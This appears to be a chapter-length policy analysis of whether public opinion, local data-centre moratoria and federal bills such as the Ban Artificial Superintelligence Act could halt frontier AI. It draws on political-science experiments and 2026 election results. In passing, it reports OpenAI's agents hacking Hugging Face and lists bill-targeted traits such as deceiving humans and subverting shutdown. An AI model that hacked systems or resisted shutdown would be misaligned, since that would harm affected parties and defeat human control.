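Lawmakers sometimes vote against their constituents because they do not know what their constituents think. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in 2008. They then gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

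In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) reanalysed the experiment's data to allow for legislators telling one another what they had learned, and concluded that the total effect was twice as large. He later found a mistake and, after correcting it, wrote that the experiment was too small to detect such sharing, so the doubled figure should be ignored. The original comparison does not depend on his reanalysis.

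A larger project had much less encouraging results. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 US legislators to use a website with estimates of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

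The difference probably lies in how and when the legislators got the information. Butler and Nickerson gave them local results on spending proposals they were about to vote on. Kalla and Porter offered estimates on a range of issues to people who had to look them up. An AI campaign that wants to use polling should therefore deliver district results to each office shortly before a vote. A national poll showing that most Americans want limits on AI is easier for a lawmaker to ignore, because it doesn't show whether people in the lawmaker's district agree.

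The New Mexico result fits both accounts of pressure. Legislators may have learned that they had permission to vote as they wished, or that voting against their constituents was riskier than they had thought. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually manage to be. However, they studied a vote on a state budget, in which no industry stood to lose its whole business.

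### Who gets a meeting

Constituents compete for attention with people who pay for campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016) measured part of the donors' advantage in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the liberal organisation CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members and discuss a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who had agreed to attend had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told a random third of the offices that the attendees were "local campaign donors" and the rest that they were "local constituents". The e-mails were otherwise identical.

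| Most senior person who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

People described as constituents and people described as donors were about equally likely to get some kind of meeting, but the donors were more than three times as likely to meet someone senior. Only eight members of Congress agreed to a meeting, three with constituents and five with donors, so that difference could be chance. The results for senior staff are much firmer. The offices did not know whether the donors had given money to their own member, so people who give large sums directly to a politician probably get at least as much access.

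Meeting with legislators may not change how they vote. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman therefore say that their results provide little evidence about how money affects legislation. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) found no effect on legislators' positions in four experiments with professional lobbyists in two state legislatures. But the lobbyists met legislators only once or twice, and lobbyists may get most of their influence from relationships that last for years.

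For an AI ban, the donors' advantage probably matters most before any vote. Opponents could tell a senior aide about lost jobs and Chinese competition while supporters explained the danger to a constituent-services staffer. Supporters can reduce that advantage if they have donors too, but a movement that gets its meetings through donors depends less on ordinary citizens.

The most famous evidence against the power of ordinary voters is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared the answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the US government then did. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted. Critics reply that average and affluent Americans agreed on most of these policies, so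 ordinary people often got what they wanted. That agreement also makes the two groups' influence hard to separate.

The wider research is just as divided. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a 2021 review by Elkjær and Klitgaard, in which some studies found that public opinion had a lot of influence and others found that it had far less than elites or interest groups. The results depended on each study's approach and statistical model. If Gilens and Page are right, a halt would need support from affluent people or powerful organisations, as well as from a majority of voters. Such support may be possible, because rich donors and AI companies have taken opposite sides on regulation.

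### Why a majority may not be enough

A poll counts everyone's answer equally, whether or not the issue would change their vote. Political scientists call an issue's influence on people's votes its salience. A popular policy with low salience can be dangerous for a politician to support.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 want to halt frontier AI and 30,000 do not. If 1% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a representative who backs the halt gains 700 votes and loses 1,200. Ignoring the majority is then the safer choice. If campaigners persuaded another 1% of the supporters to vote on the issue, the representative would gain 1,400 votes by backing the halt, which is more than the 1,200 lost, even if no opponent changed their mind.

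The wording of a poll can obscure how much restriction people want. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, a slower pace or a complete stop. Support for "stopping AI until it is safe" may also shrink when a question mentions lost medical advances or a Chinese lead. A lawmaker who expects opponents to raise these objections in campaign advertisements has good reason to discount a poll that left them out.

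Public anger about AI was common in the United States in 2026, but much of it was not about superintelligence. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, said companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and AI products they never asked for. He added that people hear the same systems may take their jobs and "maybe kill us all". Politicians can respond to anger about data centres by opposing their construction. On the day of the midterm elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. These measures let voters act on their anger without choosing a candidate because of it.

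### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily on congressional races. They spent mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

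Much of the coverage combined this money with the larger sums from the cryptocurrency industry. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026), who tracks both, put the total at $250 million, of which $170 million came from cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency groups suffered the most expensive defeat, spending $64 million on Ohio's Senate race, so that result is not evidence of what voters think of AI.

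The AI money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Both networks support candidates from both parties, and neither campaigned for a halt.

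The biggest fight between the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran in the June Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District. Sledge found that the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan reports a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him.

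Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose a candidate who wanted to leave the industry alone. Leading the Future may still have deterred other state legislators, who now know that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising if they run for Congress. But they also know that someone may spend even more to defend them.

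After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge reported that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. OpenAI's Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

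The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, nine of which had attracted AI money.

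| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
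| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, Republican | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, Republican | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in the primary | Rutinel won |

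Party explains these results better than AI policy does, although Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". AI groups supported eight Republicans in these races, and seven lost. The two groups that spent against Republicans in the general election, in Colorado and North Carolina, both got the result they wanted. Public First backed two Republicans, Marques, who lost, and Ricketts, who won. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, but two candidates are far too few to show that.

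Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many candidates with wealthy supporters lost for reasons unrelated to AI. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) describes several, including Elon Musk's choice in Texas and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson. Anger about data centres may have contributed to the Democrats' gains. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare similar districts where AI was and was not an issue, or ask voters who switched parties why they switched.

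The results also don't show how many votes the money bought. Groups often spend most where their candidate is in trouble, so a candidate who loses by two points might have lost by five without them. Groups can also make themselves look powerful by supporting candidates who are sure to win. White found that Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, yet it could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future's record in safe seats is similarly weak evidence of its influence.

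Money can also influence lawmakers without changing any election. Kalla and Broockman compare studying only the money donors spend to judging the importance of guns in robberies by counting the shots fired. A lawmaker may drop an AI bill because a super PAC might spend millions in the next primary, and no spending record would show it. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Its threat is weaker if lawmakers believe its support loses candidates votes, even if they are wrong.

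## What has public opposition actually stopped?

Campaigners have stopped technologies backed by rich companies, national governments or armed forces. They have also lost campaigns that most voters supported. The table compares five campaigns that won at least part of what they wanted with two that did not secure a halt.

| Technology | Demand | Who acted, and how | Time taken | Did the halt last? |
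|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | End public funding | Congress refused the money in 1971 | 4 years from the founding of the main citizens' group | Yes in the US, but Britain and France built Concorde |
| Zwentendorf nuclear power station, Austria | Never switch it on | Voters in a 1978 referendum, then parliament by statute | About 6 years from the start of construction | Yes |
| German nuclear power | Close every reactor | Parliament, by statutes in 2002 and 2011 | 27 years from the first big site occupation to the first statute, 48 to the last closure | Yes, after a partial reversal in 2010 |
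| New genetically modified crops in the EU | Approve no more | National governments withheld their votes from 1998 | About 2 years from the first large imports | Until 2004 |
| Nuclear weapons tests | End all tests | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union, by a 1963 treaty | 9 years from the test that alarmed the public | Yes above ground, but tests continued underground |
| Nuclear weapons (the "freeze") | Stop testing, making and deploying them | The US House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983 | 3 years to the resolution | No halt |
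| AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Pause training for six months | Nobody | None | No halt |

Seven cases can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because people mostly remember the ones that won or drew large protests. The cases are more useful for understanding how a halt comes about.

### How the halts came about

President Kennedy launched the American supersonic airliner programme in 1963. Because the government paid most of the development cost, the programme needed new money from Congress every year, and its opponents could stop it by winning a budget vote instead of passing a ban. In March 1971 the House refused the money and the Senate followed by 51 votes to 46, although President Nixon wanted the aircraft. Many Americans already knew what the aircraft's sonic booms would sound like. In 1964 the government had flown military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test reactions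 to sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

The vote did not stop supersonic travel. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, because it used too much fuel and many countries would not let it fly supersonically over land. Poor economics probably did more than Congress to keep supersonic airliners rare.

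Austria had already built the Zwentendorf nuclear plant when it held a referendum on whether to open it. Opponents won by about 30,000 votes, with 50.5% of the total. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives with no objection to nuclear power probably voted against the plant to get rid of him. He stayed in office and won the next election. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks of the referendum, and the country relied on hydropower and a new coal-fired station near the unused reactor.

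The German campaign took much longer. It helped create the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out of nuclear power with the power companies. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed its policy within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Courts later ruled that the emergency order closing the Biblis plant was unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

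The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years without passing a law against them. Each crop normally needed the support of a weighted majority of national governments, and the European Commission was reluctant to approve one without it. In 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted such rules and began approving crops again in 2004. The pause had little effect elsewhere, and the area planted with modified crops worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to about 81 million in 2004.

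Opponents of nuclear testing won a treaty that reduced fallout, the harm they could measure, but did not end testing. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's teeth. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and tested in the open air for years afterward.

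### Two campaigns that stopped nothing

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s was larger than most of the campaigns that succeeded, but it failed to stop the superpowers from building and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze referendum approved it. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a similar one, and President Reagan opposed both. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Some historians think the movement pushed Reagan towards the arms treaties of his second term.

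In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company four months later.

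The letter did not come with a bill, a ballot measure or a penalty for companies that ignored it, and it appeared before AI had become an issue that could lose a politician an election. The freeze campaign had voters' support but could not overcome opposition from a president and a Senate majority. Its failure is more discouraging than the letter's for supporters of an AI halt, because they could build a movement that large and still fail.

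### What the successes had in common

Four conditions recur among the successful campaigns, but only the supersonic airliner met all of them.

| Case | One decision could stop it | Visible harm | Substitute available | Weak military demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Yes, the annual budget | Yes, noise | Yes, ordinary jets | Yes |
| Zwentendorf | Yes, one site | No | Yes, rivers and coal | Yes |
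| German reactors | No, many sites | Yes, but in Japan | Yes, at a cost | Yes |
| Modified crops | Yes, EU approval | No | Yes, ordinary crops | Yes |
| Open-air nuclear tests | No, several governments | Yes, fallout | Yes, underground tests | No |
| Nuclear freeze | No, two superpowers | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI | No, but large data centres need permits | Partly | Partly, existing models | No |

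Visible harm seems to help public opposition succeed, but not to be essential. Austrians rejected Zwentendorf several months before Three Mile Island, the first nuclear accident to frighten much of the Western public. European consumers distrusted genetically modified crops mainly because governments had misled them about mad cow disease, and scientific bodies found no evidence that the approved crops harmed human health. A substitute was available in all five successes, and governments found it easier to give up a technology when they could get most of what they wanted another way.

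Existing models would be good enough for many users, but not for a company whose competitors are about to release something better, or for a scientist who hopes to find a cure with the next model. Armed forces want better AI too. If the nuclear cases are a guide, governments will more readily accept a limit that lets their own military work continue, as the test ban did, than one that stops it.

Only some of the harm from AI is visible. People can hear a data centre and read their electricity bills. Loss of control over a superintelligent system has no victims yet, and when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they did little harm to the general public.

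Frontier AI also lacks a public budget that opponents could cut. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the largest American technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Most of that spending needs no vote in Congress.

A technology can also decline without a ban. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the United States tightly regulates drugs, housing and even hairdressing, and argues that onerous rules essentially destroyed its nuclear power industry. Many separate permits and delays might do the same to AI, although people can use an AI model trained anywhere, whereas nuclear electricity has to come from a power station connected to the local grid. AI companies still need permission to build and connect their data centres, and this is where American opponents have had the most success.

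### How many data centres have opponents stopped?

Three organisations publish the most widely used counts. Heatmap Pro, the research service of Heatmap News, follows public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Data Center Watch is a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, keeps a tracker of cancellations (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

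| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | 4.7 gigawatts (no dollar figure) |
| Heatmap Pro | 2026, to early October | Cancelled | No total given | At least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
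| Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), which also gives a total of six for 2024. The early 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

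Relae's count best shows who stopped the projects. Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Elected or appointed local officials therefore made the final decision in 11 of the 16 cases.

The totals are much less certain. Heatmap News counted about $130 billion for the same three months in which Relae counted $64 billion. It thinks even $130 billion is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. The trackers also disagree about the trend. Data Center Watch's count fell between the first and second quarters, but Heatmap Pro's dollar total was still rising in the third.

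A proposal can also be cancelled without any local opposition, and the data centre may still be built elsewhere. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, examined an early Data Center Watch report and found that several large projects listed as blocked or cancelled had faced no local opposition. In those cases, the company behind the project had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. All three trackers belong to businesses that sell to companies worried about opposition, so these businesses have some reason to make it look serious.

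Local politicians also have reasons to take public opposition seriously. Exponent mentions Cascade Locks in Oregon, where voters removed two port authority officials in a fight over a data centre. Heatmap News estimates that about half of all projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, a far higher success rate than campaigners usually achieve in Congress.

### Moratoria and the law behind them

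Towns and counties have quickly adopted moratoria on data centers. In May 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a count of more than 54 by Good Jobs First, which monitors public subsidies to companies. By October nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other counts from that month are closer to 300, probably because definitions differ.

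Most local moratoria rest on the power to regulate land use. A council stops accepting applications for rezoning or building permits, usually for a few months or a year, while its staff write permanent rules. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended such a pause until June 30, 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted one a week after the midterm elections, although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed in a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause 7–5.

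States can restrict what their towns and counties do. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a moratorium on data centres after a state senator wrote that they had no power to impose one and threatened legal action, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*. In South Dakota, by contrast, a March 2026 law preserves local governments' right to limit or prohibit data centres (law firm McGuireWoods, 2026).

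States have stronger tools, because they issue environmental permits and regulate electricity. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Her executive order pauses state environmental permits for a year for sites able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. The largest AI sites use about twenty times that much. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid.

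Hochul acted alone, which is easier than passing a statute. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to NationofChange's *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction* (2026). By July, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, but none of the bills had produced a statewide moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

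Texas matters more to the industry than New York does. In August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator to audit every data centre that wanted to connect to the grid, and new approvals stopped until the audits were complete (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). He said the surge in demand could make the electricity supply unreliable. About 300 large data centres faced possible delays, but the order left out many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes this as one of a series of steps to slow construction before the November election.

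None of these measures regulates what a data centre does with its chips. New York's order treats a site for training frontier models the same as one for storing films if both use the same amount of power. This makes the measures easier to defend in court, since councils and states have long regulated land, water and electricity. But developers can also comply without changing their AI. For example, New York wants them to pay towards improving the grid, which a company that spends billions of dollars on chips can probably afford.

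### How developers respond

Some developers sue. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that the company behind a proposed $3.6 billion data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, claims the village introduced a ban and then a moratorium after the company had filed its plans under the existing zoning rules. The legal fees from such a lawsuit can frighten a small village even when it has a good case.

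Others try to win people over. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes public relations firms that now offer to organise town hall meetings, ghostwrite articles and track local opinion on dashboards. One firm helps to draw up agreements that promise benefits to the community in return for its support. These methods work best on residents who object to noise or higher bills, and do little to reassure someone who thinks the data centre could help to build a superintelligence.

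Developers can also build elsewhere. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist who has studied fights over unpopular facilities, says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers facing organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." Where local bans apply makes this easier. Most are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

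### Does blocking sites slow frontier AI?

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, checked each project in areas with local moratoria. It found 21 gigawatts of planned capacity there but expected delays to only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in the United States in 2027. The moratoria mostly did not apply to the projects' sites, permits or timelines. For instance, a county may pause zoning applications when the developer already has zoning approval.

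This result is compatible with Heatmap Pro's $260 billion. SemiAnalysis looked at moratoria and left out the Texas permit pause, while Heatmap Pro also counts projects that a council refused or a developer abandoned. Many of these projects were at an early stage, when a developer may be considering several sites for the same data centre. The $260 billion is also not comparable with the $800 billion that technology companies expected to spend in 2026, because companies spend the money for a large project over several years.

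Opposition is only one cause of delay. A February report by the research firm Sightline Climate said that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 might be late, but Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment alongside local opposition. SemiAnalysis accepts that some projects are late but rejects the popular claim that half of American capacity for 2026 is. Its analysts sell forecasts of the construction boom and have sometimes scorned people who doubt it, but they track individual sites, and Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also reports that construction was still growing despite the moratoria.

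Frontier laboratories would probably be among the last to feel a shortage of computing capacity, because they have so much money. If opposition removed a tenth of the capacity planned for a given year, the price of computing would rise, but the laboratories could outbid companies that wanted the same chips for less profitable work. They could also cut back on experiments to preserve their largest training runs. Only a severe shortage would stop one of those runs, although higher prices might slow the research that leads up to them.

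Public opposition could have a larger effect after 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November 2026, so a moratorium on new permits would not stop it. But the paper projects that the United States will add 62 gigawatts in 2028, most of which had not started construction, and it calls a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to that capacity. The Texas governor's order could therefore matter more than several hundred local moratoria, but only if it outlasts the election season in which he issued it.

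When the United States cancelled its supersonic airliner, people who lived under the planned flight paths got what they wanted, even though France and Britain built their own. Similarly, a town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise even if the developer builds 50 miles away, but for supporters of an AI halt, the move only delays the data centre.

The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* argues for a federal moratorium on new data centres because developers may respond to one state's restrictions by building in a neighbouring state with weaker ones. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium that would last until Congress passed laws protecting workers, consumers and the environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, most observers thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill would stop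 developers from avoiding restrictions by moving to another state, but it covers only new construction, so companies could continue to train models in their existing data centres.

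## What can a legislature do, and what stands in its way?

The data centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would also block upgrades to existing AI sites, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Companies therefore could not get around it by putting new chips in old buildings. They could still train AI on the machines they already have, and Congress would have to regulate the training itself to stop that.

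### A legislature's tools

A ban makes an activity illegal for everyone, while a licensing law makes it illegal without official permission. A developer who wants to resume work under a ban has to persuade the legislature to change the law, but under a licensing law only has to persuade an agency. The conditions for a license can be so strict that the law amounts to a ban, or so loose that getting a license is a formality.

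Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has already proposed compulsory testing in Congress. His bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour and would fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee in September 2025.

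Legislatures also control public money. Since 1996 Congress has forbidden the use of federal health research money for work that destroys human embryos, but private laboratories have continued such work with their own funds. A similar rule for AI would end the companies' government contracts but leave them free to train models. Public money matters more for enforcement, because a ban without paid inspectors would depend on the companies' honesty.

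Committees can order executives to testify and hand over documents, as long as the inquiry could inform legislation. If a witness refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. A hearing can put evidence of danger on the public record without a Senate supermajority or the president's signature, though it can't stop a training run. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, so they can use this power sooner than any other.

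Congress can also write rules for the courts and the armed forces. It can let the attorney general sue for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), decide which court hears a company's appeal, and make developers pay for the harm their models cause. It could also use the annual defence bill to forbid the Pentagon from buying or training particular kinds of AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

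Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system.

**Definitions.** The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

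The first part of the definition depends on which humans a court compares the system with. Suppose a system outperforms the average adult at 70 out of 100 tasks but the best specialists at only 20. A court would find it illegal only if the comparison was with the average adult. The second part is hard to test because nobody can safely let a system try.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", even if they are far from superintelligent. These include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

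**The pause** would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below that limit, which is ten times higher than the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Stan reports that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

The length of the pause would therefore depend on the people who set up the department. A president who wanted AI development to continue could staff it quickly and approve weak rules, while a president or Senate majority that wanted a longer pause could delay appointing its leaders. The Department of Homeland Security was running within about four months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI department would inherit far fewer officials and would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies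 it regulated.

After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

**Destruction.** The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. This is the hardest part of the bill to carry out, because officials have no way to verify that a model is gone.

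**Penalties.** People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be dissolved, which Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". American companies normally get their charters from a state, often Delaware, but the federal government could revoke the new federal charter itself.

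**Other countries.** The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, work with allies and export controls.

### Would it ban today's AI?

Supporters say the companies have admitted they may lose control of what they are building. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let them make the technology more advanced, and Casar said no other industry sets its own rules according to how much risk it is willing to take. Some of the industry's staff agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

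Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the precursor clause covers models already in use. The clause would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six listed traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If that description is accurate, the bill would make these models illegal. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations, in which someone knowingly takes an unjustified risk of breaking the law, as well as to deliberate ones.

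Schlangen is right about the wording he quotes. The ban on deception, read literally, could even cover a program that bluffs at poker. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the medical breakthroughs that AI could bring. His statements weaken an argument supporters could make, that the ban should cover present models if they are already dangerous. Congress could keep existing services running by limiting the clause to models trained after a certain date, but that would also leave in use the models that the sponsors describe as able to hack.

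Others who want strict rules object to making the ban permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, is open to a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone, which he expects would leave the country behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would allow more powerful systems once developers show an independent authority that they can control them.

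Marcus thinks this would give companies a reason to work on safety, because they could earn permission without a new act of Congress. For supporters of a ban, that is also the danger, because Aguirre's rule would let one agency, under commercial and political pressure, decide that a system was safe enough, whereas only Congress could repeal a ban.

### A kill switch and a "skinny bill"

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current cloud prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year.

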